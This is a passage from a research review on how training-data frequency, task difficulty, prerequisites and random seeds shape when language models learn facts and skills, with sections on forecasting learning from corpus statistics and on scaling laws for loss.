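| 5% | 38% |
| 20% | 74% |

The list format never appeared in training. When the 5% of facts appeared as extra reworded statements instead of requests, the models recalled only 0.3% of the test facts in a list. Retrieval therefore seems to be a separate skill with its own frequency in the training data. A fact may be common enough for a model to store, but the model may still fail the test because similar requests are rare in training.

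### Updated facts and changing web text

Researchers can also study when models learn facts by continuing to train them on newer text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) describes training three models on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places. After each pass through the pages, the researchers asked ten questions about each person or place, and counted that person or place as learned if the model's average score was at least 60%. The models repeatedly learned and forgot the people and places that were common in the original training data, and hardly ever learned the rare ones. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that frequency in the original training data is the strongest predictor of whether a model learns an update.

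Their average scores point to a different explanation:

| Model | Frequent subjects, before and at best | Rare subjects, before and at best |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 49%, 56% | 33%, 42% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60%, 63% | 44%, 47% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 38%, 50% | 22%, 33% |

The rare subjects gained about as much as the frequent ones but started further below the 60% threshold, so much of the apparent effect of frequency on new learning may come from the threshold.

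More exposures did not always improve recall. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest model on the 100 main pages for 100 passes, recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed. The loss on the training text kept falling or levelled off, so it did not show that the model was forgetting.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, studied knowledge whose presence on the web may change from year to year. They used eight point-in-time models of the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 benchmark questions, they measured how much the models' predictions for the correct answer varied between years. They then tracked questions with high and low variation through the training of six other models.

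The two groups scored about the same at the first checkpoints, but by the end the high-variation group was ahead in 34 of 36 comparisons, by 7.3 points on average. If variable knowledge were simply rarer, models should learn it later, which partly fits these results, but they should not end up better at it. The score measures variation in predictions, not frequency, so it is only indirect evidence about how frequency affects timing. Much of the gap seems to reflect difficulty, since it shrank to 3.7 points after one adjustment and to 1.4 after a fuller one.

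### Frequency or something that comes with it

Common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. They are usually about better-known subjects, so the training data contain more related information. They also appear in more phrasings, and older facts have had more time to spread across the web. Any of these differences could produce a correlation between frequency and recall.

Kandpal and colleagues found no sign that questions about rare facts are harder in themselves. People who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest related training documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when given a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, OLMo scored 64% on frequent subjects and 61% on rare ones when given the right page, compared with 49% and 33% from memory before the update. Rare facts seem to be difficult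 mostly because models have trouble remembering them.

Kandpal and colleagues tried to separate the frequency of a fact from the fame of its subject by looking at questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. On these questions, accuracy was not correlated with the number of documents that mentioned the subject or the number that mentioned the answer. A famous subject therefore doesn't seem to help much if the fact is almost absent from the training data. But models get few of these questions right, so an effect would be hard to detect.

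A high count can also help a model give the right answer for the wrong reason. If "Barack Obama" appears with "Chicago" more often than with any other city, a model may say that he was born there, ignoring the word "born". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tested for this shortcut in 32 models. Retraining every model on altered data would have been too expensive, so they estimated the effect from existing data with a formula from causal inference:

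P(Y | do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

X is whether an answer is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model predicts that answer, and z is how often the subject and answer appear together. The formula compares cases with the same z, then averages over all values of z. The effect was significant, so some of the correlation between frequency and accuracy may come from models choosing the answer that appears most often with the subject. For many facts that answer is correct, so a model can answer correctly without having learned the relation.

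The adjustment covers only the influences in Elazar and colleagues' causal diagram, which doesn't include the age of a source. Su and colleagues' yearly models might help account for age, but the year a page was collected can be much later than the year the fact first appeared online.

Variety of phrasing is just as hard to separate from frequency in natural text. A document count is the same whether a fact appears in 100 copies of one sentence or in 100 different sentences. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining test doesn't separate the two either, because deleting documents also deletes the phrasings in them. So far, researchers have done so only by planting facts in training data, where they can vary the wording and hold the number of exposures fixed.

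## Skills whose order frequency does not explain

Two facts of the same kind, such as two countries' capitals, are about equally hard to learn, so little besides frequency could explain which one a model learns first. Abilities differ much more in difficulty. Reversing a word is harder than copying it, and a model that can't multiply will struggle with any problem that requires multiplication. The quantization model assumes that skills are independent, but if some skills make others easier to learn, a model could learn a rare skill before a common one.

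### A similar order in different models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues test what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before combinations of them. They wrote 91 short tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or "b" into "B", and the other 38 chain simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

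Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned skills averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions early, then changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. With relative thresholds, the average correlation drops to about 0.5, and some pairs fall below 0.1.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each task appears in the training data. If the models' corpora contain skills in similar proportions, frequency alone would produce a similar learning order in every model. This is plausible, since Kandpal and colleagues found that the frequency rankings of trivia facts were closely correlated across corpora. The most informative pair is Amber and Crystal, two models with 7 billion parameters from the same project. Amber's training data were mainly natural language and Crystal's were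 weighted towards code, yet the orders in which they learned the tasks correlated at 0.87. That is some evidence against frequency as the explanation, but only if the extra code changed the relative frequencies of these tasks. Adding code need not change how often plurals appear in the data compared with translation.

The results for composite tasks also don't separate frequency from difficulty. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite no earlier than its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in three before both. Text that requires a composite skill also requires its parts, so the parts are at least as common. Frequency and difficulty therefore both predict that models will learn the parts first.

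The figure of 54 may also overstate support for the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues count a composite as passing if it appears at the same checkpoint as its parts, or if the model never learns it. Fourteen of the 38 composites involve reversing a word, and models usually scored zero on reversals throughout training.

The tests may also have caused some of the inversions. All three cases where a composite preceded both its parts involve finding a first letter. The simple task is to find the first letter of a sentence, while the composites require finding the first letter of a single word, which may be easier.

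Liu and colleagues also predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the model represents in a similar way. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. This suggests that chaining operations is partly a skill of its own, which a model can lack even when it has learned every operation in the chain.

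### Counting the names of concepts

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether frequency predicts which concepts models acquire first in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. Their concepts are criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model follows an instruction to label texts by a concept. A second model is given the labels and writes an instruction to reproduce them, which the first model applies to new texts. If the new labels match those from the original instruction, the concept has been communicated.

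Spangher and colleagues studied 1,270 concepts using 14 fully trained models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. They scored each model's general capability on 240 judgments that a program can check, then fitted an S-shaped curve to each concept's results against capability. They defined the concept's onset as the midpoint of its curve. "Early" therefore means that weaker models already have the concept, not that models learn it early in training, since the study used no checkpoints for this test.

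To estimate each concept's frequency, they counted the main words in its name, and each adjacent pair of those words, in Dolma, a large public corpus, then averaged the logarithms of the counts. If exposure drives acquisition, concepts with more common names should have earlier onsets, so frequency and onset should be negatively correlated. They fixed the method and the criterion for success before counting.

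The smaller of Spangher and colleagues' two tests used 37 concepts for which they could estimate how capable a model must be to need only the concept's name. For example, Llama-70B could work from the name "concise wording and clarity", while Llama-8B also needed a definition, and Llama-3B needed both a definition and an explanation. They required a correlation of −0.35 or lower in two model families, with confidence intervals entirely below zero. None of the 12 versions of the analysis gave a clearly negative correlation, and most estimates were slightly positive.

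Across all 1,270 concepts, the correlation between frequency and onset was +0.033, with an interval from −0.022 to +0.088. The correlation varied by subject. It was −0.18 among criteria for press releases, where concepts with more common names tended to have earlier onsets. For humour and creative writing, it was +0.13 and +0.12, the opposite of the prediction.

This is a clear null result for name frequency, but name frequency is a poor measure of how much practice a model gets. The words "active" and "voice" are common, but they appear mostly in texts that have nothing to do with grammar. Texts can also use a concept without naming it, as every sentence in the active voice does. Dolma is also a stand-in for the models' actual training data, which their developers have not released.

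The onsets are also uncertain. For 884 of the 1,270 concepts, results were still improving at the most capable model, so some midpoints lie beyond the range of the data. For example, "Provide context and continuity" has an onset of 3.79 on the capability scale, but the most capable of the 14 models scored 2.6. Such errors make any real correlation harder to detect.

The names may also have been too common for frequency to matter. The typical count was around a million, whereas accuracy on planted facts levels off after at most about a thousand exposures. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that frequency matters for rare facts, but it shows that how often the words in a skill's name appear in training data doesn't predict when models learn the skill.

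### Difficulty against frequency

A model may learn part of a rare task before it finishes learning a common one. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks, each made up of features of different strengths. A stronger feature accounts for more of its task's loss. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility:

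utility of a feature = frequency of its task × strength of the feature

Suppose that the features of every task have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and that task B is a tenth as common as task A. Setting A's frequency to 1 gives these utilities:

| Feature | Utility in task A | Utility in task B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Third | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Fourth | 0.063 | 0.006 |

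The first feature of the rare task, B, ranks above the fourth feature of the common task, A. If doing A well takes four features and doing B well takes only one, a network with room for four features will do B well but not A. The proof is about which features a trained network keeps, but Huang and colleagues expect networks to learn features in the same order.

Huang and colleagues also inserted new tasks into the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, varying how common and how complex the tasks were. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In the simple networks, interference between tasks partly explained why size mattered. Narrow networks learned a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it while training on common ones. When the rare task's overall frequency stayed the same but its appearances were spaced further apart,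 narrow networks retained less of it, while wide networks were hardly affected.

Competition for shared parameters also causes the Domino effect. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues found that a modular network, which gives each skill its own parameters, can learn skills in parallel.

### When one skill requires another

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, kept the frequencies of a set of artificial tasks equal and varied whether the data included the parts of a harder task. They extended multitask sparse parity, in which control bits determine which of the other bits a network must use. In their version, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is then the parity of all the bits they select.

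One experiment used four simple tasks, each depending on its own four bits out of 64, and a combined task that depends on all 16 of those bits. When the training data contained the five tasks in equal proportions, networks learned the simple tasks first. Of 40 networks with different random seeds, 27 went on to learn the combined task within two billion examples. When the data contained only the combined task, none of 40 networks learned it, although they saw at least as many examples of that task.

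The simple tasks break up a search that is otherwise too large. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network can compute the four simple parities, it only needs to combine them. Networks with a single hidden layer have no later layer in which to combine the parities, and they learned the combined task much more slowly. But they still did better when the data included the simple tasks, so reusing the parities in a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

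This result is a serious problem for a simple frequency account, because removing the simple tasks raised the combined task's share of the data from 20% to 100%, yet the networks no longer learned it. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived", and parity is an extreme case because a partial solution does not reduce the loss. Partial mastery of most language skills probably does reduce the loss, which would make prerequisites helpful but not essential.

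### Learning a rare construction from common ones

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked how models learn this construction. It occurs 2,448 times in their corpus of 100 million words, or in about one of every 5,000 utterances. They trained small models on the corpus and tested them on sentences outside it. A model got an item right only if it preferred the correct phrase to each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

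Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without any of the 2,448 examples still scored 47%. Misra and Mahowald then replaced every example with a scrambled version, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version scored only 37% on the scrambled pattern. The models therefore did better on a pattern they had never seen, but which has close relatives in English, than on one they had seen thousands of times that resembles nothing else in the language.

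To find out which relatives helped, they removed the construction together with one kind of related phrase at a time:

| Phrases removed or reduced | Number affected | Effect on the unseen construction |
|---|---|---|
| "The usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| "A few plums" and "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| "A" or "an" before an adjective, cut until no more common than before a number | 571,874 | Large drop |

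Removing 571,874 random utterances did less harm than any of the three changes with large effects, so losing that much text doesn't explain those effects. The phrases that look most like the construction did not matter, which shows how hard it is to tell by inspection which examples help a model learn a skill.

With the number of examples of the construction in the data fixed at 1,224, models generally learned it better if the examples used many different words.

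Misra and Mahowald tested only finished models and a single construction. They show that related phrases affect how well a model learns a rare pattern, but they did not test whether those phrases affect when the model learns it. If related phrases also help during training, a model could easily learn a rare pattern with many common relatives before a somewhat more common pattern with none.

### A head start from logic

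In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, in which it had to write the next step of a derivation. They then discarded the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They trained a second model on the same text starting from random weights, so every language skill had the same frequency for both models.

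Cheng and colleagues tested the models on 17 tasks from the implicit curriculum study. The model that began with logic reached an average score of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without logic. It finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the other model. The gains were clearest for word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks. On a standard grammar test, the two models scored nearly the same throughout.

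The kind of formal material used first mattered. Training first on matching brackets gave a final score of 80.3%, and training first on procedures such as sorting gave 76.8%. The bracket model finished with the same text-prediction error as the logic model, but its task scores were seven points lower.

The saving of 36 billion tokens is less certain than the difference in final scores. The model without logic finished below 80%, so it had presumably reached that level and then fallen below it, and the point at which it first reached 80% may depend on noise. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one model with early formal training reached 80%, which favours those models. Even so, the ten-point gap is hard to attribute to how often skills appear in the language data, because that data was identical across the models.

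### What changes with the random seed

Two models with the same design and data can learn a skill at different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. In one test, the models had to predict the next number in a list that had begun to repeat.

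Models of the same size learned to continue the list after widely different numbers of training steps, and some of the smaller ones never learned. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues found the same pattern on three other tasks, including one in which the model has to work out which person a sentence refers to.

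The delay comes from attention, because repeating a list requires the model to find the earlier copy and attend to what came next. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

They also trained small transformers to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The outputs were about equally hard, and they were equally frequent because every example required all 16. Transformers trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. So chance can decide the order when skills are equally frequent and about equally hard, but this result doesn't show that chance can outweigh a large difference in frequency.

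Chance seems to matter most for rare items. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seeds. The models came to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones.

Averaging over seeds can hide differences between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that near the size at which an ability emerges, models trained with different seeds fall into two groups, those that have learned it and those that haven't. The average score can then rise smoothly with size even though few models score close to it. For the same reason, a single training run is weak evidence about which of two similarly common skills is usually learned first.

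### Counting every example that exercises a part

Defenders of the frequency account can reply that these studies count too few examples. A sentence containing "a few days" gives a model practice at something it needs for "a beautiful five days", so a skill's effective frequency should include every example that exercises any of its parts. Adding the 62,744 related phrases to the 2,448 direct examples makes the rare construction about 27 times as common. Logical derivations could likewise count as practice at keeping track of symbols, which reading comprehension requires.

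Minniti and colleagues include a version of this in their theory. Their formula for the time it takes to learn a computation is κ/p, or difficulty divided by frequency. The frequency p, which they call demand, is the fraction of examples that require the computation, whatever task those examples belong to.

Demand alone can't explain the experiment with combined parities, because every example of the combined task requires all four simple parities:

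| Training data | Examples that require a given simple parity | Networks that learned the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| Four simple tasks and the combined task | 40% | 27 of 40 |
| Combined task only | 100% | 0 of 40 |

Demand for the parts was two and a half times as high in the data from which no network learned the combined task. An example can require a part without helping the network learn it, because knowing one of the four parities doesn't improve the answer to the combined task. Minniti and colleagues' formula can account for this through κ, which includes how much progress each relevant example produces. But much of the explanation is then difficulty rather than frequency.

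If researchers can choose κ after seeing the results, the formula fits any order. In one of Minniti and colleagues' networks, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared. On the task they highlight, the network learned the task's own parity first, although demand for the shared one was much higher. This is consistent with the theory if the shared parity was harder to learn, but predicting the order would require a separate measurement of difficulty.

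Demand can also depend on how the network solves a task. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which a network can compute the answer to a "child" task from the answer to its "parent". Networks learned the parents first when child examples were 1.1 times as common as parent examples, but learned most of the children first when child examples were five times as common, apparently by finding a direct solution. A child example exercises the parent's computation only if the network uses that computation, which depends on the frequencies. Effective frequency therefore depends partly on training, and we can't always count it beforehand.

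Researchers can still test the idea if they specify the parts and their difficulty before the run they want to explain. Nam and colleagues did something similar when they measured how slowly a network learned one parity task and used the result to predict how it would learn five. In the parent and child experiment, the switch somewhere between ratios of 1.1 and 5 implies that learning the child directly is between 1.1 and 5 times as hard as learning the parent. More runs could narrow that range, which should then predict the order for new pairs of the same kind.

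Researchers could use removal experiments like Misra and Mahowald's to estimate how much each kind of related example helps a language model learn a skill, then change the training mixture and predict which skills the model will learn earlier or later. The account would fail if those estimates didn't hold for the new mixture, or if models still learned skills with the same effective frequency and measured difficulty in a consistent order across many seeds.

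## What can be forecast from data statistics alone

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested that researchers could forecast a model's future capabilities by estimating how often each skill would help prediction in the training corpus. To turn that frequency into a date, a forecaster also has to know how many exposures the model needs, and a rule that connects the two. The simplest rule is division:

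tokens until learned = exposures needed / exposures per token

A skill's frequency can be counted from the data alone, but the number of exposures needed to learn it depends on the model's size, the optimizer and the rest of the text, so measuring it requires training a model. The rule that predicts when a skill is learned from these two quantities also needs checking against trained models, because it assumes that exposures arrive at an even rate, that each contributes equally to learning, and that the model forgets nothing.

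The order in which a model learns skills and facts is easier to forecast than when it learns each one. If two facts need the same number of exposures, the model learns the more common one first, whatever that number is.

Calibration may not require much compute. Nam and colleagues fitted a single factor to one task, then predicted when a network would learn five parity tasks. In another case, the phases that small models went through when learning to compare countries partly recurred in larger models. A forecaster could start by measuring the threshold on a small model, but would need to correct it for model size.

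### A worked forecast

Suppose that a model needs 100 exposures to learn a fact. If the fact appears 5 times per billion tokens, the model should learn it after 20 billion tokens. If the fact appears 0.05 times per billion tokens, the date is 2 trillion. Other assumptions move these dates a long way:

| Assumption | Fact appearing 5 times per billion tokens | Fact appearing 0.05 times per billion tokens |
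|---|---|---|
| 100 exposures | 20 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| 10 exposures | 2 billion | 200 billion |
| 1,000 exposures | 200 billion | 20 trillion |
| 100 exposures, with a multiplier of 1.5 | 30 billion | 3 trillion |
| 100 exposures, with forgetting | 30 billion | Never |

The planted-fact experiments found thresholds ranging from roughly 10 to 1,000, and the dates forecast from these extremes differ by a factor of 100. Lu and Zhang measured a multiplier of about 1.5 for 4-bit training on web text, which is a small correction by comparison.

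The last row uses the forgetting rate from the earlier dilution example, in which nothing remains of an exposure after 100 billion tokens. Suppose the threshold of 100 exposures came from an experiment lasting 10 billion tokens. By the end, forgetting would have reduced those 100 exposures to the equivalent of 36 fresh ones, so a fact has to reach that level to be learned. The common fact reaches it after 30 billion tokens. The rare fact levels off at about half a fresh exposure. On these assumptions, a model can't learn any fact that appears fewer than about 3.3 times per billion tokens, however long it trains.

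This seems much too pessimistic. OLMo-7B could name the constellation for most stars, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only about 0.01 times per billion tokens on average. Either the model can guess many of the answers, or the forgetting rate, which was measured over much shorter periods, is wrong for long runs.

Errors in the count also change the forecast. If the figure of 5 per billion comes from counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer, and only a third of those documents state the fact, the first forecast moves from 20 billion tokens to 60 billion.

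A single date is also too precise a forecast, because the chance that a model knows a fact rises gradually during training. Lu and Zhang's recall curve for web text gives a 20% chance that the model knows the common fact by 2 billion tokens and an 80% chance by 20 billion. The formula that Christoph and colleagues fitted to real facts gives a slower rise, from 34% at 2 billion tokens to 62% at 200 billion for their best model.

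*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* provides some direct evidence that such forecasts can work. It reports that pretraining corpus statistics predicted when models learned held-out facts, without recalibration. But it also shows why a simple count can fail. In a randomized test on artificial languages, giving otherwise identical facts deeper statistical evidence (roughly, patterns that appear only in longer combinations of tokens) delayed early learning more than fourfold.

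Counts are much less informative about individual sentences. Nik Khah ran 747 sentences from six novels through pairs of OLMo-2 and Pythia models of similar size, and tested whether the model whose corpus held more copies of a sentence predicted it better. Among sentences from the same novel, the rank correlation was −0.08 for the smaller pair of models, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Most of these sentences had tens of copies. The relationship was clearer above about a thousand copies, but those sentences were famous lines common in both corpora, so the comparison could not separate the effect of exposure from that of fame.

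### Predicting how fast the loss falls

The most successful forecast from data statistics is of total loss. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and colleagues use two properties of the text to predict how fast a language model's loss falls as its training set grows.

The first property is how much extra context helps. Let H_n be the conditional entropy, which is the average surprisal of the next token for a perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens. More context can only lower it or leave it unchanged. They assume that it approaches its floor, H_∞, as a power law:

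H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The second property is how quickly the relationship between two tokens weakens with distance. For each distance n, a table lists the probability that each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, minus the probability expected if they were unrelated. The table's largest singular value, which measures its strongest pattern, falls as n^(−β).

A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the training data reveal that it matters. With P training tokens, chance errors in the table shrink as 1/√P, just as the error in an opinion poll shrinks with the number of people asked. The strongest pattern stands out from these errors when

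n^(−β) > c/√P, or equivalently P > c² × n^(2β)

where c is a constant. This is the data threshold for using context of length n. With β = 0.88, using ten times as much context takes about 58 times as much data.

Solving for n gives the longest context that a model trained on P tokens can use, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that range, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at that length. Putting the length into the first formula gives

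L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The condition about making good use of context matters because, if a model is slow to learn from nearby tokens, that slowness determines the exponent instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen with shallow networks and with models that only count short sequences. They checked context lengths of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style transformer, and the loss at each length approached its limit faster than the total loss fell.

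#### TinyStories and WikiText

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained a separate transformer for each of many training set sizes and measured the slope of the loss on logarithmic axes.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
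| Correlation exponent, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted loss exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured loss exponent, first eight points (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The formula agrees well with the measured slopes, even though it was not tuned to them. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger training sets, reaching between 0.149 and 0.175 with 12 points. The theory predicts a departure once the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length.

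A second test measures the loss separately for each context length. The loss when predicting from 2 tokens of context follows a different curve from the loss with 30. When Cagnetta and colleagues multiplied each loss by n^γ and divided each training set size by n^(2β), the curves nearly coincided. This supports the data threshold more directly than the total loss does, because it tests when each length of context becomes useful.

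The theory predicts when a model can use a token 30 places back, but not when it learns each skill that might rely on that token, such as closing a quotation, remembering a character's name or keeping to a topic.

#### How much of this came from the data alone

Counting is enough to estimate β, but Cagnetta and colleagues used trained models to estimate γ. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so most long contexts never recur and counts give little information about what follows them. The researchers therefore used the losses of the model trained on the most data as estimates of H_n, so their forecast of the slope came after the largest training run.

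This may be avoidable. Other kinds of model gave consistent results, including one based on infini-gram, which predicts from counts and needs no trained network. An earlier estimate of γ, from compressing mostly news text, was 0.23. Combined with WikiText's β, it would give a loss exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.14.

The measurements also cover a short range. The central estimate of γ for WikiText uses only three context lengths, and β comes from distances up to 32 tokens because the correlations fall at a different rate beyond that. Even the largest training sets made only a few tens of tokens of context usable. The fits also omit the floor on the loss, and adding one nearly doubled the exponent when Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia models. An exponent gives only the slope of the curve, so forecasting an actual loss also requires the curve's height and floor.

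Evidence from longer contexts is mixed. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) finds that the average number of bits needed to encode text keeps falling as the context length doubles twelve times, in both books and scientific papers. The information that one stretch of a book gives about the next grows as a power of the stretch's length, with an exponent of 0.60 to 0.66. If conditional entropy follows a power law, this exponent should equal 1 − γ, which puts γ between 0.34 and 0.40, somewhat above the values in the table. However, *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so an apparent power law might come from limited samples.

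Liu and Gore raise a more serious objection in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They accept that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 match early training of large language models, but say the loss later falls faster, with an exponent near 1/3. When they let the exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. A hundredfold increase in data cuts the excess loss by 48% with an exponent of 0.141, and by 78% with an exponent of 1/3.

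Liu and Gore think softmax fixes the later exponent, while the data mainly affect the coefficient, which sets the height of the curve. If so, a forecaster would know the exponent without looking at the text, but would need a formula for calculating the coefficient from text statistics. Liu and Gore say the mechanism behind the coefficient is still unclear.

Word frequencies are enough to forecast the loss of a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous one and represents words with fixed random vectors. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive how this loss depends on the length of the vectors, the vocabulary size and the steepness of the word frequency distribution. Their predictions closely match results on two collections of English text. The formula describes the effect of limited model size, so it forecasts how much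 a larger model would improve, but not when during training a skill is learned.

### Why abstract skills are harder

A forecaster can't count uses of arithmetic or irony by searching a corpus, because no string marks every use. These skills also lack clear boundaries. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) allows a skill to be as narrow as writing questions in Spanish about some Wikipedia articles, or as broad as predicting the text of tax court rulings. "Addition" is far more common if it includes totals on receipts and the ages of people in obituaries than if it covers only written sums, so the predicted date of learning it depends on the definition.

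Models can also reach the same answer in more than one way. A model can memorize 7 + 5, but memorizing every sum like 2534 + 7261 (an example from Michaud and colleagues) would be very inefficient. How often calculation would help prediction therefore depends on what the model has already memorized, which cannot be determined by searching the corpus.

### Keywords, classifiers and gradients

The easiest way to estimate the frequency of an abstract skill is to count words that tend to go with it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) does this for models' written reasoning. It detects backtracking from words such as "wait", "actually" and "reconsider", and checking one's work from words such as "verify" and "make sure". In a training corpus, this method would also count unrelated uses of these words, such as "wait" in a sentence about waiting for a bus, and it would miss corrections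 that writers make without announcing them.

Even in reasoning, words associated with checking can become more common without the skill improving. During the first 20 steps of fine-tuning on one programming test, these words became about three times as frequent in correct answers, while accuracy fell from 37.5% to 14.8%.

A language model can instead check each document for the skill. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes using a model with 32 billion parameters to label reasoning behaviours in 200,000 documents sampled from two collections of mathematical text. *AALC* (2025), which labels similar behaviours in models' answers, calls this approach more robust than keywords because it can recognize behaviours that have no explicit marker.

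Classifiers can greatly overestimate how often a rare skill appears. Suppose a skill appears in one document in 10,000, so a sample of 200,000 contains 20 examples. If the classifier wrongly flags one document in 1,000, it adds about 200 false examples, and the estimated frequency is about 11 times the true one. Human labels can't always correct this error. When choosing about 100 language skills for a test, *Skill-Mix* (2023) dropped some because even human graders found it hard to tell whether a text showed them.

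Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta with gradient clustering, which requires no list of skills. But they clustered only tokens that the model already predicted well, so the clusters can't give the frequency of a skill that the model has yet to learn. The method also puts each token in one cluster, though most tokens probably depend on several skills.

The method from Kangaslahti and colleagues handles this last problem better, but it needs many checkpoints from a completed training run. Both methods would be more useful for forecasting if researchers could find skills in a small model, count how often each one helps, and predict when a larger model will learn them.

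For now, classifiers are probably the best choice for a skill that someone can describe clearly. Researchers could then test the labels by training a model on the labelled passages. If adding them doesn't make the model learn the skill sooner, the classifier is probably counting the wrong thing. The work on cognitive behaviours already uses its classifier to extract passages showing particular behaviours and turn them into training data.

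### The date of one abstract skill

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) comes closest to forecasting when a model learns an abstract skill. An induction head is a transformer component that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the passage and the current token is "A", the head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

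They trained models on web text with different batch sizes, B (passages per step), and context sizes, C (tokens per passage), and fitted this formula:

tokens until induction heads form = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Predicted and observed learning times had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts learning after about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 passages and 407 million for a batch of 512. The text is the same in both cases, so no one could have predicted the ninefold difference from its statistics alone.

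Frequency had more effect on whether induction heads formed than on when they formed. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages containing a repeated pair of tokens while keeping batch and context size fixed. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and with too little repetition they did not form. The amount of repetition had no statistically significant effect on when they formed, but there were too few runs to rule out a moderate effect.

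One experiment used artificial text generated from the word-pair statistics of English. It varied how often a token reappeared after an earlier pair, as in "A B … A", and how reliably "B" came next. Models formed induction heads when such reappearances made up 10% of tokens and "B" followed 90% of the time, but not when the two figures were reversed. Copying "B" gives the right answer on 9% of tokens in both cases, although in the second case it is wrong for most reappearances. A forecast based only on how often a skill helps would miss this difference.

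### Hidden corpora and changing data

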